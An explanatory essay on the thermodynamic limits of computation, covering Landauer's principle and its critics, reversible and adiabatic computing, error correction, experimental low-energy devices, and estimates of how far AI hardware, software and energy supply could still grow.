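Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, concedes that the principle is in a sense a restatement of the second law, but argues that it still helps explain why the demon fails. Researchers still dispute whether the demon's measurements or the erasure of its memory produces the required entropy. *Maxwell's Demon and the Thermodynamics of Computation* sides with Bennett against Earman and Norton, while *Maxwell's Demon Is Foiled by the Entropy Cost of Measurement,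 Not Erasure* (2025) returns to the older view that measurement does. Using a restatement of the second law to defend that law is circular, but this hardly matters for a growing computer, because a consequence of the second law limits it just as firmly as an independent law would. Frank's derivation also avoids the circularity by starting from the one-to-one laws of microscopic physics.

Norton's other complaint is that the proofs omit fluctuations, the random jolts that every molecule receives from its neighbours. In *The Simply Uninformed Thermodynamics of Erasure*, Norton (2025) accepts a minimum of *k* ln 2 for what he calls strong erasure, in which one fixed procedure works on either value and leaves no trace of it in the surroundings, but he argues that no real process can come close to this minimum. A molecular process can always run backwards by chance, and the odds that it has finished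 rather than returned to its starting point are e^(Δ*S*/*k*), where Δ*S* is the entropy it creates. If Δ*S* is only *k* ln 2, the odds are 2 to 1. For odds of 20 to 1, the process must create about 3*k* of entropy, and for odds of 10^15 to 1, about 35*k*, or fifty times the Landauer minimum. Norton applies this to every molecular process, so even operations that erase nothing would have to create a minimum amount of entropy.

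Myrvold (2020), in *Shakin' All Over*, replies with a proof that includes fluctuations and does not assume that any process is reversible. It concerns averages over many runs. If one procedure resets both 0 and 1, and on average creates entropy *a* when it starts from 0 and *b* when it starts from 1, then

e^(−*a*/*k*) + e^(−*b*/*k*) ≤ 1.

The entropy increases from resetting a 0 and resetting a 1 can both equal *k* ln 2, but they can't both be smaller. If resetting a 0 adds only 0.1*k*, resetting a 1 must add at least 2.35*k*. Myrvold also argues that fluctuations don't prevent a process from coming arbitrarily close to reversible. If the controls change slowly enough, random gains and losses of work largely cancel, and the average approaches the ideal value even when single runs differ widely from it.

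Stochastic thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work in small fluctuating systems, also treats the problem this way, and the experiments with beads rely on that theory. The control runs by Jun and colleagues took an average of only 0.05 *kT* of work, which seems hard to reconcile with large, unavoidable dissipation in every molecular process. But the group counted only the work done on the particle and left out the camera, computer and electrodes that drove the process, where Norton's extra entropy could arise.

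Even then, if one driving mechanism moved a billion bits through each step together, the 35*k* of entropy needed to keep it moving forwards would add very little per bit. Norton's argument is good reason to doubt that single-molecule machines can work at the limit, but it doesn't establish a much higher limit for large ones. A growing machine also couldn't use the argument to erase bits with less heat, because Norton's estimate of the heat is higher than Landauer's.

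### Paying with angular momentum instead of energy

Joan Vaccaro and Stephen Barnett have proposed a way to erase a bit without using energy. Their method replaces the warm surroundings with a reservoir of particles with spin, a form of angular momentum that can point up or down. If both directions have the same energy, the reservoir can absorb entropy without absorbing heat. Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain that erasing the bit then requires angular momentum, and that the second law still holds.

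Suppose 10 per cent of the spins in a large reservoir point up and the rest point down. Turning one more spin up adds one unit of angular momentum, *ħ*, and raises the reservoir's entropy by *k* ln 9, since there are nine spins down for every one up. To absorb one bit of entropy, *k* ln 2, the reservoir must therefore gain at least (ln 2)/(ln 9) = 0.32 *ħ*. If half the spins already pointed up, the reservoir's entropy would be at its maximum and it could not absorb any more.

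Erasure gradually uses up the order in the reservoir. When 10 per cent of the spins point up, each spin has 0.47 bits of entropy and can take at most another 0.53. A machine that erased 10^20 bits per second would therefore use up at least 1.9 × 10^20 spins per second. Unlimited matter could replace them, but only if the new spins arrived already aligned. Aligning random spins is also erasure, and the entropy removed from them would have to go somewhere else.

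A machine with unlimited matter could also stop erasing and store its unwanted bits in new memory. At one bit per carbon atom, 10^20 bits per second would fill about two milligrams of carbon per second, or 63 kilograms a year. This is little material, but the atoms must start in a known state. If they start in random states, the machine has to reset them before writing to them, which produces as much heat as erasing the old bits would have.

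## How reversible computing avoids that heat, and what it still costs

A computer that keeps a record of every step never has to erase anything, but the record soon fills its memory. Landauer gave up on reversible computing for that reason, according to Quanta Magazine (2025). Bennett's 1973 method solves this by running the calculation backwards once it is finished, which turns the record back into zeros without losing any information.

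### The Toffoli gate

The Toffoli gate can compute AND without losing information. It has three inputs and three outputs. The first two bits, *a* and *b*, pass through unchanged. The third, *c*, flips only if *a* and *b* are both 1.

| Input *a b c* | Output *a b c* |
|---|---|
| 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 |
| 0 0 1 | 0 0 1 |
| 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
| 0 1 1 | 0 1 1 |
| 1 0 0 | 1 0 0 |
| 1 0 1 | 1 0 1 |
| 1 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
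| 1 1 1 | 1 1 0 |

No two rows have the same output, so the output determines the input. Applying the gate twice restores the original bits, because the second flip cancels the first.

If *c* starts at 0, the third output is 1 only when *a* and *b* are both 1, which is AND. If *c* starts at 1, the third output is the opposite, NAND, and NAND gates alone are enough to build any logic circuit. The gate can also copy a bit, because the third output equals *a* when *b* = 1 and *c* = 0. Toffoli gates can therefore compute anything ordinary gates can, but as Bennett (1982) explains in *The Thermodynamics of Computation*, they may leave extra bits behind.

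### Clearing the leftovers by running backwards

Suppose a machine has to find out whether three input bits are all 1. It has two scratch bits and an answer bit, which all start at 0. With the inputs 1, 1 and 1, Bennett's method goes like this:

| Step | Inputs | Scratch 1 | Scratch 2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AND the first two inputs into scratch 1 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
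| AND scratch 1 and the third input into scratch 2 | 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Copy scratch 2 into the answer | 1 1 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Undo the second AND | 1 1 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Undo the first AND | 1 1 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each step is one Toffoli gate, and applying the same gate again undoes an AND. The answer has to be copied before the computation runs backwards, because running backwards would otherwise clear it along with everything else.

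The method works because the inputs and the program fully determine the leftovers, so running the program in reverse can remove them. It can't remove anything else, such as random data from another source. According to Bennett's original paper, *Logical Reversibility of Computation*, the method takes about twice as many steps as an ordinary computer and needs a possibly large amount of temporary memory.

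The machine also has to keep the input. In the example, seven of the eight possible inputs give the answer 0, so keeping only the answer would lose information. If every input gives a different answer, the machine can sometimes get rid of the input too. It runs a program for the inverse problem to compute a second copy of the input from the answer, then uses that copy to cancel the first. This is practical only if the inverse problem is easy. Condon, Doty and colleagues (2026), in *The Thermodynamic Complexity of Circuits*, point out that it can't be done efficiently for a one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. A fast reversible program that turned the input into the answer and left nothing else behind would also invert the function when run backwards. Multiplying two large prime numbers is the usual candidate for a one-way function.

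A machine that solves many problems in a row therefore collects old inputs. *Thermodynamic costs of Turing Machines* (2019) also points out that the energy needed for a full cycle has to include the energy needed to clear any extra output a reversible machine has stored.

### Trading memory for time

The temporary record grows with the length of the calculation. A program that runs for a billion steps may need a billion entries in its record, even if the ordinary version uses only a few thousand bits of memory. In 1989 Bennett found a way to avoid using most of this memory, but the calculation takes longer.

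A reversible computer can divide the calculation into short segments and store occasional checkpoints, which are complete copies of the program's working memory. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* describes a version that splits the calculation in half. The machine computes to the midpoint and stores a checkpoint, then continues to the end and stores the result. Afterward, it runs the first half in reverse to clear the checkpoint. It splits each half in the same way, down to single segments. Each added level of halving allows a calculation twice as long but triples the work.

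Dividing the calculation into more than two parts at each level needs more checkpoints and less time. For a calculation of 1,024 segments, the choices include:

| How the machine divides the calculation | Segment runs, forwards and backwards | Most checkpoints stored at once |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 parts in one level | 2,047 | 1,024 |
| 32 parts, each divided into 32 | 3,969 | 63 |
| Halves, ten levels deep | 59,049 | 11 |

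For an ordinary program that takes *T* steps and uses *S* bits, *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) gives the reversible version's time as proportional to *T*^(1+*a*) and its memory as proportional to *S* log *T*. Here *a* can be as small as desired, but a smaller *a* means storing more checkpoints. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved that no other checkpoint method needs less memory than halving. Another kind of method needs only about as much memory as the original program, but it can take exponentially longer, according to *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games*.

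Nobody knows whether every program has a reversible version that matches it in both time and memory, up to a constant factor. Condon and colleagues report that the best general methods still increase at least one of the two. Many specific programs do better. Bennett gives the example of solving differential equations numerically, which reversible programs can often do with no penalty.

Unlimited matter makes it easy to supply the memory for this trade-off. With halving, doubling the length of a calculation adds only one checkpoint, and a machine with spare memory can finish sooner by storing far more checkpoints than halving requires.

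Circuits that erase their inputs can also produce less heat by taking longer. Condon and colleagues compared two ways to find the AND of *n* random bits. A tree of gates, which combines the bits in pairs and then combines the results, takes about log₂ *n* rounds, but the entropy it creates beyond the Landauer minimum grows in proportion to *n*. A chain that takes in one bit at a time needs *n* − 1 rounds, but its excess entropy stays below a fixed amount however long the chain is.

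### Billiard balls, slow charging and random motion

A reversible program avoids heat only if the machine running it wastes little energy on friction and noise. *Conservative Logic* (Fredkin and Toffoli, 1982) develops the theory behind a computer made of billiard balls. A ball at a starting position represents 1, and a missing ball represents 0. The balls bounce off fixed mirrors and each other, and their final positions give the answer. Two crossing paths act as a logic gate because a ball leaves along a deflected path only if both balls were present. If the collisions were perfectly elastic, the machine would run at full speed on the energy that first set the balls moving, and that energy could be recovered at the end.

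Bennett showed that tiny errors would quickly disrupt this machine. Because the balls are round, a small error in position changes the angle of the next bounce. Each collision between balls roughly doubles the error, so an error of one part in 10^15 reaches full size after about 50 collisions. Even with perfect balls and perfect aim, the changing gravity of turbulent gas in the atmospheres of nearby stars would scramble the paths within a few hundred collisions. The machine could correct the paths every few collisions, but removing the information about each error would release heat. Square balls that always stayed parallel would not amplify errors, but Bennett notes that square atoms do not exist in nature.

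Electrical circuits can approach reversibility by working slowly. An ordinary chip charges a wire by suddenly connecting it to the full supply voltage *V*. If the wire has capacitance *C*, this turns ½*CV*² of energy into heat, whatever the resistance of the switch. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually, so that the wire's voltage never lags far behind the supply. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives the heat from charging a wire through a resistance *R* over a time *τ* as

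*E* = (*RC*/*τ*)*CV*²,

provided *τ* is much longer than *RC*. When the supply voltage falls again, the charge flows back and the supply recovers its energy.

For example, suddenly charging a wire with a capacitance of 10^-15 farads and a resistance of 10,000 ohms from a 1-volt supply wastes 5 × 10^-16 joules. Charging it over one nanosecond wastes 10^-17 joules, and charging it over ten nanoseconds wastes 10^-18 joules. But real circuits also leak current the whole time. If the leak wastes 10^-10 watts, it adds 10^-18 joules over ten nanoseconds and 10^-17 joules over a hundred, so taking longer than ten nanoseconds increases the total loss. Thornton also includes a loss from imperfect switches and an imperfect supply, which does not depend on speed.

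Logical reversibility saves more energy in adiabatic circuits than Landauer's limit alone would suggest. The charge representing a bit has to return along a path that depends on the bit's value, and that path exists only if the circuit can undo the step that set the bit. Thornton points out that erasing a bit in such a circuit therefore wastes energy on the scale of *CV*² rather than *kT* ln 2. In the example, *CV*² is about 350,000 times larger.

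The Brownian computer, which Bennett favoured, uses thermal noise to move through a calculation. Its parts fit together so that random jostling can move them only to the next step or back to the previous one. The enzyme RNA polymerase, which copies genes one letter at a time in living cells, works in a similar way. It can add a letter or remove the last one, and the concentrations of the surrounding chemicals determine which happens more often. If the supply of new letters is 10 per cent above its balance point, the enzyme takes 11 steps forward for every 10 back. Each net step forward then dissipates *kT* ln(11/10), or about 0.1 *kT*. In bacteria, the enzyme copies about 30 letters a second and dissipates about 20 *kT* per letter.

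A machine that turns an energy *w* into heat at each step is e^(*w*/*kT*) times as likely to step forwards as backwards. For small *w*, its speed is proportional to *w*, so halving the heat per step also halves the speed. If *w* is zero, the machine is equally likely to step either way. Condon and colleagues explain that a calculation of *t* steps then takes about *t*² random steps, after which the chance of finding the machine at its final step is about 1/*t*. A million-step calculation would take about a trillion random steps and leave about a one-in-a-million chance of reading the answer.

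Bennett's remedy is to use a little energy to drive the machine forward at every step, and more at the last. By his formula, a machine that uses 0.1 *kT* per step needs an extra 6.9 *kT* at the last step to stay in its final state 99 per cent of the time, however long the calculation was.

Driving the machine too gently also causes more mistakes per step of progress. A fixed proportion of all steps, forwards and backwards, go wrong, and a gently driven machine mostly goes back and forth. Bennett estimated that a copying enzyme that makes one mistake per 10,000 steps would get about one letter in 1,000 wrong at 0.1 *kT* per letter, and almost everything wrong at 0.0001 *kT*. Colder or larger parts would make fewer mistakes, so this limit depends on the hardware.

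### Why faster operations release more heat

Adiabatic circuits and Brownian machines both waste less energy per operation when they run more slowly. Hannah Earley argued in *A Universal Constraint on Computational Rates in Physical Systems* (2022) that any computer in thermal contact with its surroundings must behave this way. She started from the errors that thermal noise causes. The computer has to find and correct these errors to keep running, and each correction passes entropy to the surroundings.

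To perform more operations per second, a computer needs more active parts. With twice as many parts, noise causes errors twice as often. Each error also creates about twice as much entropy, because a larger machine has many more wrong states it could have ended up in. The entropy produced per second therefore grows with the square of the speed:

entropy per second ≥ *ην*²/*z*.

Here *ν* is the number of operations per second, *z* is the number of times per second that the machine checks for errors, and *η* depends on the temperature and the design. Dividing by *ν* gives

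entropy per operation ≥ *ην*/*z*.

Frequent checks reduce errors because of the quantum Zeno effect. Over short intervals, the chance of an error grows with the square of the time since the last check, so checking twice as often halves the errors per second. The Margolus–Levitin bound limits how often a machine with a given energy can check. If the surroundings disturb the machine too strongly for the Zeno effect to work, Earley obtains the same law with *z* replaced by the number of separate parts the machine is divided into.

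As with slow erasure, more matter reduces heat by spreading the work over more and slower parts. If a machine at this limit performs 10^9 operations per second and releases 1 *kT* of heat in each, ten such machines running at a tenth of the speed do the same work with a tenth of the heat. Unlike erasure, these operations have no *kT* ln 2 minimum, so the heat per operation can be as small as desired, though never zero while the machine runs. Earley also describes a simple network of chemical reactions that, when run slowly, releases heat exactly according to this law, so the bound could not be much stricter in general.

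The proof assumes that noise affects the parts independently and that the computer can't exploit any lasting link with its surroundings. Better isolation could reduce the heat further. Pidaparthi and Lent simulated a completely isolated quantum device and found that the wasted energy fell exponentially as switching slowed, rather than in proportion to the switching speed. When the device was in contact with warm surroundings, the proportional relationship returned. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) also considers superconductors and superfluids, which carry currents without friction because so many of their particles share the lowest energy state. But a computer has to change state, so it can't stay in the lowest one, and it would again be exposed to noise.

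Levitin and Toffoli, in *Thermodynamic cost of reversible computing*, had already found that heat per second grows with the square of the speed, but for a different reason. They supposed that every step goes wrong with a fixed probability *ε*. By the Margolus–Levitin bound, a faster quantum bit needs a wider gap between its energy levels, and an error then turns more energy into heat. For a single quantum bit that performs *R* steps per second, they give the least heat per step as

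*E* = *εhR*/2,

where *h* is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule seconds. At 10^12 steps per second and one error in a million steps, this is 3.3 × 10^-28 joules.

Earley objects that this formula does not show what happens when a given device slows down. Levitin and Toffoli assume that each device runs at the top speed its energy allows, so in their formula a lower *R* means a different device with a narrower gap. For a single device, the heat per step is *ε* times a fixed amount of energy, so it falls only if *ε* falls. Levitin and Toffoli hold *ε* fixed, while Earley calculates how it changes.

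A calculation that Levitin and Toffoli make in passing supports Earley's approach. Besides the energy that an error turns into heat inside the device, they consider the heat that must eventually reach the surroundings, which is the entropy of the errors times the outside temperature. In the example, surroundings at 300 kelvin would have to absorb at least 6 × 10^-26 joules per step, nearly 200 times the first figure. This amount depends on the error rate per step but not on the speed, so a machine in warm surroundings can reduce it only by making fewer errors.

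### Errors have to leave the machine

Running a program backwards can't remove an error caused by noise, because the program did not produce the error. If the noise that flipped a bit left no trace inside the machine, the machine has to get rid of the information the error added.

*Limitations of Noisy Reversible Computation*, by Aharonov, Ben-Or and colleagues, analyses a circuit of reversible gates that receives all its bits at the start and gets no fresh ones later. At every step, noise flips each bit with probability *p*. The gates leave the total information unchanged, but each round of noise multiplies it by at most (1 − 2*p*)². If *p* is 1 per cent, the circuit keeps at most 96 per cent of its information at each step. A circuit that starts with a million bits of information has less than one bit left after 342 steps.

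Starting with more matter hardly helps. With a trillion bits, the machine lasts only twice as long, 684 steps. It needs a steady supply of bits in a known state to absorb errors as they happen. Aharonov and colleagues note that noisy reversible circuits are as powerful as ordinary ones if fresh bits can enter at any time.

According to *Reversible Fault-Tolerant Logic*, the machine can use reversible operations to concentrate the disorder from errors into fewer bits, then replace only those instead of every bit that might be wrong. If each of a million bits has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, their errors contain about 81,000 bits of entropy, so about 81,000 fresh bits are enough. The paper also gives an error level above which reversible computing is pointless. A Toffoli gate can imitate an irreversible NAND gate by discarding 1.5 bits of entropy per operation, so if correcting errors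 already discards more than that, the machine might as well use ordinary logic.

*Fault-tolerant quantum computation versus Gaussian noise* (2008) points out that a noisy computation of unlimited size needs surroundings that can absorb unlimited heat, however low the error rate.

### Do learning and thinking require erasure?

Landauer's principle implies that erasing information takes energy, but not that acquiring or maintaining it does. The principle is often stated more strongly than the evidence supports. *Dissipative Learning* (2026), for instance, says that any system must expend energy to acquire, maintain or erase information. But a machine can acquire information by copying it into blank memory, and Bennett described how a small magnet, moved slowly enough, could copy the state of another while wasting as little energy as desired. Storage doesn't need a constant supply of energy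 either. Some electronic memories draw power all the time, but magnetic ones use it mainly when a bit changes. Over very long times even a magnet can flip by chance, and correcting that error produces heat.

Zhao, Zhang and Preskill proved in *Learning to erase quantum states* (2025) that learning itself requires no minimum amount of energy. A source produces many copies of an unknown quantum state, one of *m* possibilities. The learner identifies the state from a few of the copies, using only reversible steps. It records the conclusion, then runs the learning process backwards to clear everything else. Once it knows the state, it can also reset all the copies without producing heat, by reversing the procedure that prepares that state. Heat is produced only if the learner finally erases its conclusion, and amounts to log₂ *m* times *kT* ln 2. With 1,024 possibilities, that is 10 *kT* ln 2,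 regardless of the number of copies.

So learning can reduce the heat of erasure, because data has less entropy for a machine that has learned its structure. A million binary digits of π look random, but a machine with a program that computes them can turn them back into zeros with no minimum heat. It can't do the same with the results of a million coin tosses. Zhao and colleagues also found that, under standard assumptions in cryptography, some quantum states have a simple description that no fast method can discover. Any practical procedure for erasing many copies of these states therefore releases almost as much heat as if they were random.

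Ordinary learning programs lose information, so they must release a minimum amount of heat. *The Thermodynamic Costs of Simple Linear Regression* (2026) calculates this minimum for fitting a straight line to data. In this case, the finished model adds nothing to the minimum as long as the computer keeps the model for later use.

Thinking, in the sense of working out what follows from information already in memory, is a calculation like any other. The machine can clear the intermediate steps by Bennett's method and keep the conclusion, which takes up some blank memory. To free that memory later, the machine can derive the conclusion again, if it still has the premises, and use the new copy to cancel the old one.

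Observation is harder to reverse than computation. As Hanson (1992) points out in *Reversible Agents*, an AI system keeps observing a changing world, rather than taking one input and returning one output. A robot exploring a maze might note the position of every wall. If the walls stay put, it can retrace its path, compare each note with the wall it describes and clear the note reversibly. If a wall has moved, the robot can't clear the old note this way, so it must either keep it or erase it and release heat. Summarising quickly leaves it with fewer such notes. For example, when it reaches a dead end, it can clear its detailed notes on the way out and leave only a mark at the entrance.

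Still, the heat from discarding observations can be small compared with the heat that reversible computing saves. The earlier machine erases 10^20 bits per second at 300 kelvin, so it gives off at least 0.29 watts. Suppose it erases one bit per operation and receives 10^12 bits per second from its sensors. If it computed reversibly and erased only its sensor data, the minimum would be 2.9 billionths of a watt, even if none of the data were predictable. Friction and errors would add to this, but the heat from erasure would no longer depend on how many operations the machine performed, only on how much sensor data it erased.

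*Reversibility and Adiabatic Computation* generalizes this way of counting. It measures the irreversibility of getting from one memory state to another as the number of extra bits supplied at the start plus the number of leftover bits erased at the end, however many reversible steps come between. For a machine with a full memory, the minimum heat released by storing something new therefore depends on what the machine erases to make room. It can clear a table of prime numbers reversibly by recomputing it, but erasing a unique observation that nothing else in its memory or surroundings can reproduce releases at least *kT* ln 2 of heat per bit.

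## How far present computers are from the limits

Today's AI chips give off millions of times more heat than Landauer's principle requires. Closing that gap would let a machine do far more computing for the same heat, without any extra matter.

### From erased bits to arithmetic operations

Landauer's principle applies to bit erasures, but chip makers count arithmetic operations, such as multiplying two numbers. Forethought, a research organisation, gives a rough conversion in *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). An operation that combines two 8-bit numbers into one erases 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate results. At 300 kelvin, Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10^20 erasures per joule, or about 3 × 10^19 operations. Forethought estimates that today's chips perform about 10^13 operations per joule, a factor of about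 3 million below that limit.

The gap is wider for more precise arithmetic. According to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, performs up to 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule on 16-bit numbers. At 20 erasures per operation, the limit would be 1.7 × 10^19 operations per joule, about 12 million times higher.

Ten erasures is a low estimate for an 8-bit operation. A standard 8-bit multiplier contains 64 AND gates. If each gate discards its inputs, the gates together lose about 76 bits before the circuit adds their outputs. To erase only ten bits, the multiplier would have to clear its intermediate results reversibly. For circuits that can't do this, the gap is a factor of less than half a million.

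### What ordinary chips can still gain

Nearly all processors use CMOS, a technology that stores bits as electric charge. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how efficient CMOS could become without reversible circuits. The paper considers 4-bit arithmetic because it uses the least energy and is often precise enough for AI programs.

One estimate of the limit starts with the energy used by transistors. Holding a bit reliably takes perhaps 10 to 100 times the Landauer energy, and a transistor in an ordinary chip loses that energy when it switches. A minimal 4-bit multiplier has about 300 transistors, of which about a tenth switch in each operation. Thirty switches at 3 × 10^-20 joules each would allow 1.1 × 10^18 operations per joule. On less favourable assumptions, 3,000 switches at 10^-18 joules each would allow only 3.3 × 10^14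 operations per joule.

Computers also use energy to move data through wires. Fetching one bit from a separate memory chip takes about 5 × 10^-12 joules, some thirty times as much as a 16-bit arithmetic operation. The energy needed to charge a centimetre of wire at a given voltage has barely fallen in the past decade or two, and better insulation could reduce it by a factor of about four at most. Spacing the wires further apart would also reduce it, but the chip would be larger and signals would take longer to cross it. Even light travels only 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of the H100.

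Ho and colleagues put the limit for ordinary chips, including leakage, at 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, about 200 times better than the chips of 2023. The Landauer limit for 4-bit arithmetic, assuming five erasures per operation, is about 15,000 times higher than that. Epoch AI found that the efficiency of leading AI chips improves by about 40 per cent a year. At that rate, ordinary chips would improve 200-fold in about 16 years.

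Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) estimates less room for improvement, with conventional chips only about a factor of ten from their limit. Part of the difference may be that this figure concerns the energy of individual devices, while Ho and colleagues also allow for circuits that switch fewer transistors per operation.

### Chips that reuse their energy

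Adiabatic circuits, which change voltages gradually and recover the charge's energy, could go beyond these limits. The most advanced example is Ice River, a test chip from Vaire Computing. In August 2025 it used about 30 per cent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

Other reports give figures that look different but agree with this one. They use the recovery factor, which is the energy an ordinary circuit would waste divided by the energy the new one wastes. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* gives factors of 1.41 for an adding circuit and 1.77 for a simple array of capacitors. The adder wastes 71 per cent of the usual energy, a saving of 29 per cent, and the capacitors save 44 per cent. Simulations had predicted a factor of 2, which is the 50 per cent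 saving Clarke reported in *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy* before the chip arrived. Kahn (2025) also reported Vaire's claim that its components could halve the electricity used in many computations.

A factor of 1.41 is tiny compared with a gap of millions. The chip matters more as a demonstration because, according to Frank, it is the first to combine reversible logic with an on-chip power supply that recovers and reuses energy. Earley told Clarke that a second chip would focus on the logic, which was deliberately simple in the first. In April 2026 Peddie, in *Vaire Computing bets on reversible chips*, still described the company's silicon as a proof of concept. The list of articles on Vaire's website runs to September 2026 and includes no measurements from a second chip.

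DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, counts about a dozen research programmes that made adiabatic chips. Many of the chips worked, but none led to a product complex enough to sell. DeBenedictis mainly blames the inductor, usually a coil, which takes energy back from the circuit and returns it in the next clock cycle. If an adiabatic chip does the work of a 100-watt chip but draws only 10 watts, about 100 watts must still flow between the logic and the inductor, so small percentage losses in the inductor matter a great deal. An inductor with a quality factor of 100 loses about 6 per cent of its stored energy in each cycle, which limits the saving to about sixteenfold however good the logic is.

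As a remedy, DeBenedictis proposes the kinetic inductor, a superconducting strip that stores energy in the motion of its charge carriers instead of in a magnetic field. Such strips can sit closer together and handle more power in the same area. DeBenedictis calculates that one layer of them could handle 425 milliwatts on a 4-millimetre-square chip that controls quantum computers and uses at most 165 milliwatts. Nvidia's B200, a newer AI chip than the H100, would need hundreds of layers. These results come from analysis and simulation, not from a working reversible chip.

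### Superconducting memory and spin logic

Superconducting circuits can waste very little energy. Experimenters have passed bits around a ring of superconducting circuits up to 1.4 billion times a second, losing less than *kT* ln 2 at each step. This does not break Landauer's limit, because moving a bit does not erase it. A type of superconducting logic that runs at 2 to 10 gigahertz has measured losses within a factor of 1,000 of the limit.

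A memory bit came much closer to Landauer's limit in October 2026. *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (Fridman, Keren and colleagues, 2026) describes a bit made from a vortex, a tiny whirl of current with a magnetic field running through its centre, in a niobium film at 4.2 kelvin. Irregularities in the film give the vortex two resting places a few nanometres apart, which can represent 0 and 1. The researchers pushed the vortex back and forth with an alternating current and tracked it with a magnetic sensor on the tip of a needle, which could detect movements of about 0.3 nanometres. The force does no net work over a full cycle if the vortex moves exactly in step with it, but if a barrier holds the vortex back and it jumps late, some energy turns into heat, and the researchers can calculate how much from the delay.

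In the least wasteful pair of resting places, a full cycle used as little as four times the energy of the Landauer limit. A full cycle differs from an erasure because the vortex crosses the barrier twice and always starts from a known side, while a random bit is already in the right place half the time. In the group's simulations of fast driving, an erasure therefore used a quarter of the energy of a full cycle. The figure of five times the limit reported in the news comes from such a simulation, at 150,000 cycles a second.

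This pair of resting places would also make a poor memory. With no driving current, the vortex jumped between them about 7,000 times a second, so it would lose its bit in well under a millisecond. For another pair, the simulations put the rate of spontaneous jumps at 10^-45 per second, but that pair wasted the most energy when driven. Fridman and colleagues expect that a working memory could run at up to 250 megahertz with energy use about ten times the limit.

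*Classical Reversible Computation by Quantum Coherence* (Loss, 2026) proposes a Toffoli gate made of three spins. Each bit is the spin of a hole (a missing electron) in a quantum dot, a tiny region of a germanium chip. Voltage pulses make the middle spin hop between two dots, where it turns about different axes. Its turning rate in one of the dots depends on the spins on either side, and Loss timed the hops so that after 12 of them the middle spin has flipped only if both neighbours point down.

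Like other reversible gates, this one is not subject to the Landauer limit. Its heat comes from losses in the insulation around the electrodes, which Loss estimates at 4 × 10^-22 joules per hop. Twelve hops release 4.8 × 10^-21 joules, or 125 times the Landauer limit at 4 kelvin. Smaller electrodes, better insulation and lower voltages could reduce the total to between 0.1 and 0.7 times the limit. So far the gate exists only in theory and simulation.

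Both devices have to run at about 4 kelvin. Amir (2026) points out in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* that refrigeration greatly reduces the memory bit's advantage. Even a perfect refrigerator would use 70 joules of work to remove each joule of heat at 4.2 kelvin, which cancels the gain from the lower Landauer limit. Real refrigerators use about 330 joules, according to Loss's figure.

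| Device | Evidence | Energy, as a multiple of the limit at about 4 kelvin | Energy with refrigeration, as a multiple of the limit at 300 kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vortex bit, full cycle | Measured | 4 | 19 |
| Vortex bit, one erasure | Simulated | 5 | 23 |
| Spin gate, losses assumed for an existing device | Calculated | 125 | 560 |
| Spin gate, improved design | Calculated | 0.1–0.7 | 0.4–3 |

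According to figures that Ho and colleagues collected, an ordinary logic gate uses between 35,000 and 35 million times the room-temperature energy limit, so the cold devices would still be far more energy-efficient.

Errors reduce the spin gate's energy advantage. In simulation it fails up to 0.53 per cent of the time, so precise work would need many copies of each gate and a majority vote, which erases bits. Loss calculates that the 125-fold version would use about 30,000 times less energy than the best possible gate made of ordinary transistors, but only about 1,000 times less once both have the copies they need. Refrigeration would reduce that advantage to roughly tenfold at best, though the improved design would do better. AI programs that tolerate occasional errors might need fewer copies.

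### Adding up the room for growth

Hardware efficiency is only one source of growth. Forethought measures growth in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. Effective compute can grow through better software, better chips or more chips, and Forethought counts the growth from each in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten.

Forethought estimates that **software** could become 9 to 15 orders of magnitude more efficient, with 12 in the middle. It estimates that a person learns everything they know with about 10^24 arithmetic operations. Extrapolating from earlier models, it assumed that training GPT-6 would take 10^29. If each of those operations is as useful as one in a brain, software could become 100,000 times more efficient, or 5 orders, by matching people. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 orders because brains are not ideal learners. For example, people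 spend little of their lives studying, and evolution had to build brains within biological constraints.

This is the least well-supported part of the budget. Estimates of how much computing a brain does are very uncertain, and the extra 4 to 10 orders of magnitude are a judgement about how much better than a brain a learner could be. No law of physics sets that limit. Some tasks may also need a minimum amount of computation, whatever software is used.

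Present chips are about 6 orders of magnitude from the Landauer limit, a factor of 3 million. Ordinary technology can close a little over 2 of those orders. Circuits that erase their intermediate results have less room to improve than this gap suggests, and reversible circuits have more. The gap also assumes room temperature. A machine in deep space that could shed its heat at 3 kelvin would gain another 2 orders.

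The energy used by AI chips could grow by 5 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought estimated in March 2025 that these chips used 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. That share could grow a hundredfold, and solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply about 3,000-fold. Together, these would multiply the energy used by AI chips by 300,000, a little over 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing all the Sun's light would multiply it by another billion, or 9 more orders of magnitude.

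The last figure looks too low. The world uses about 3.4 × 10^12 watts of electricity on average, so AI's share was roughly 3 to 10 gigawatts. The Sun gives off 3.8 × 10^26 watts, which is between 10^16 and 10^17 times as much, or nearly 17 orders of magnitude more. Forethought gets 14 orders partly because it leaves most of the energy for other uses. Approaching either figure would also require building enough solar collectors and computers to use that energy.

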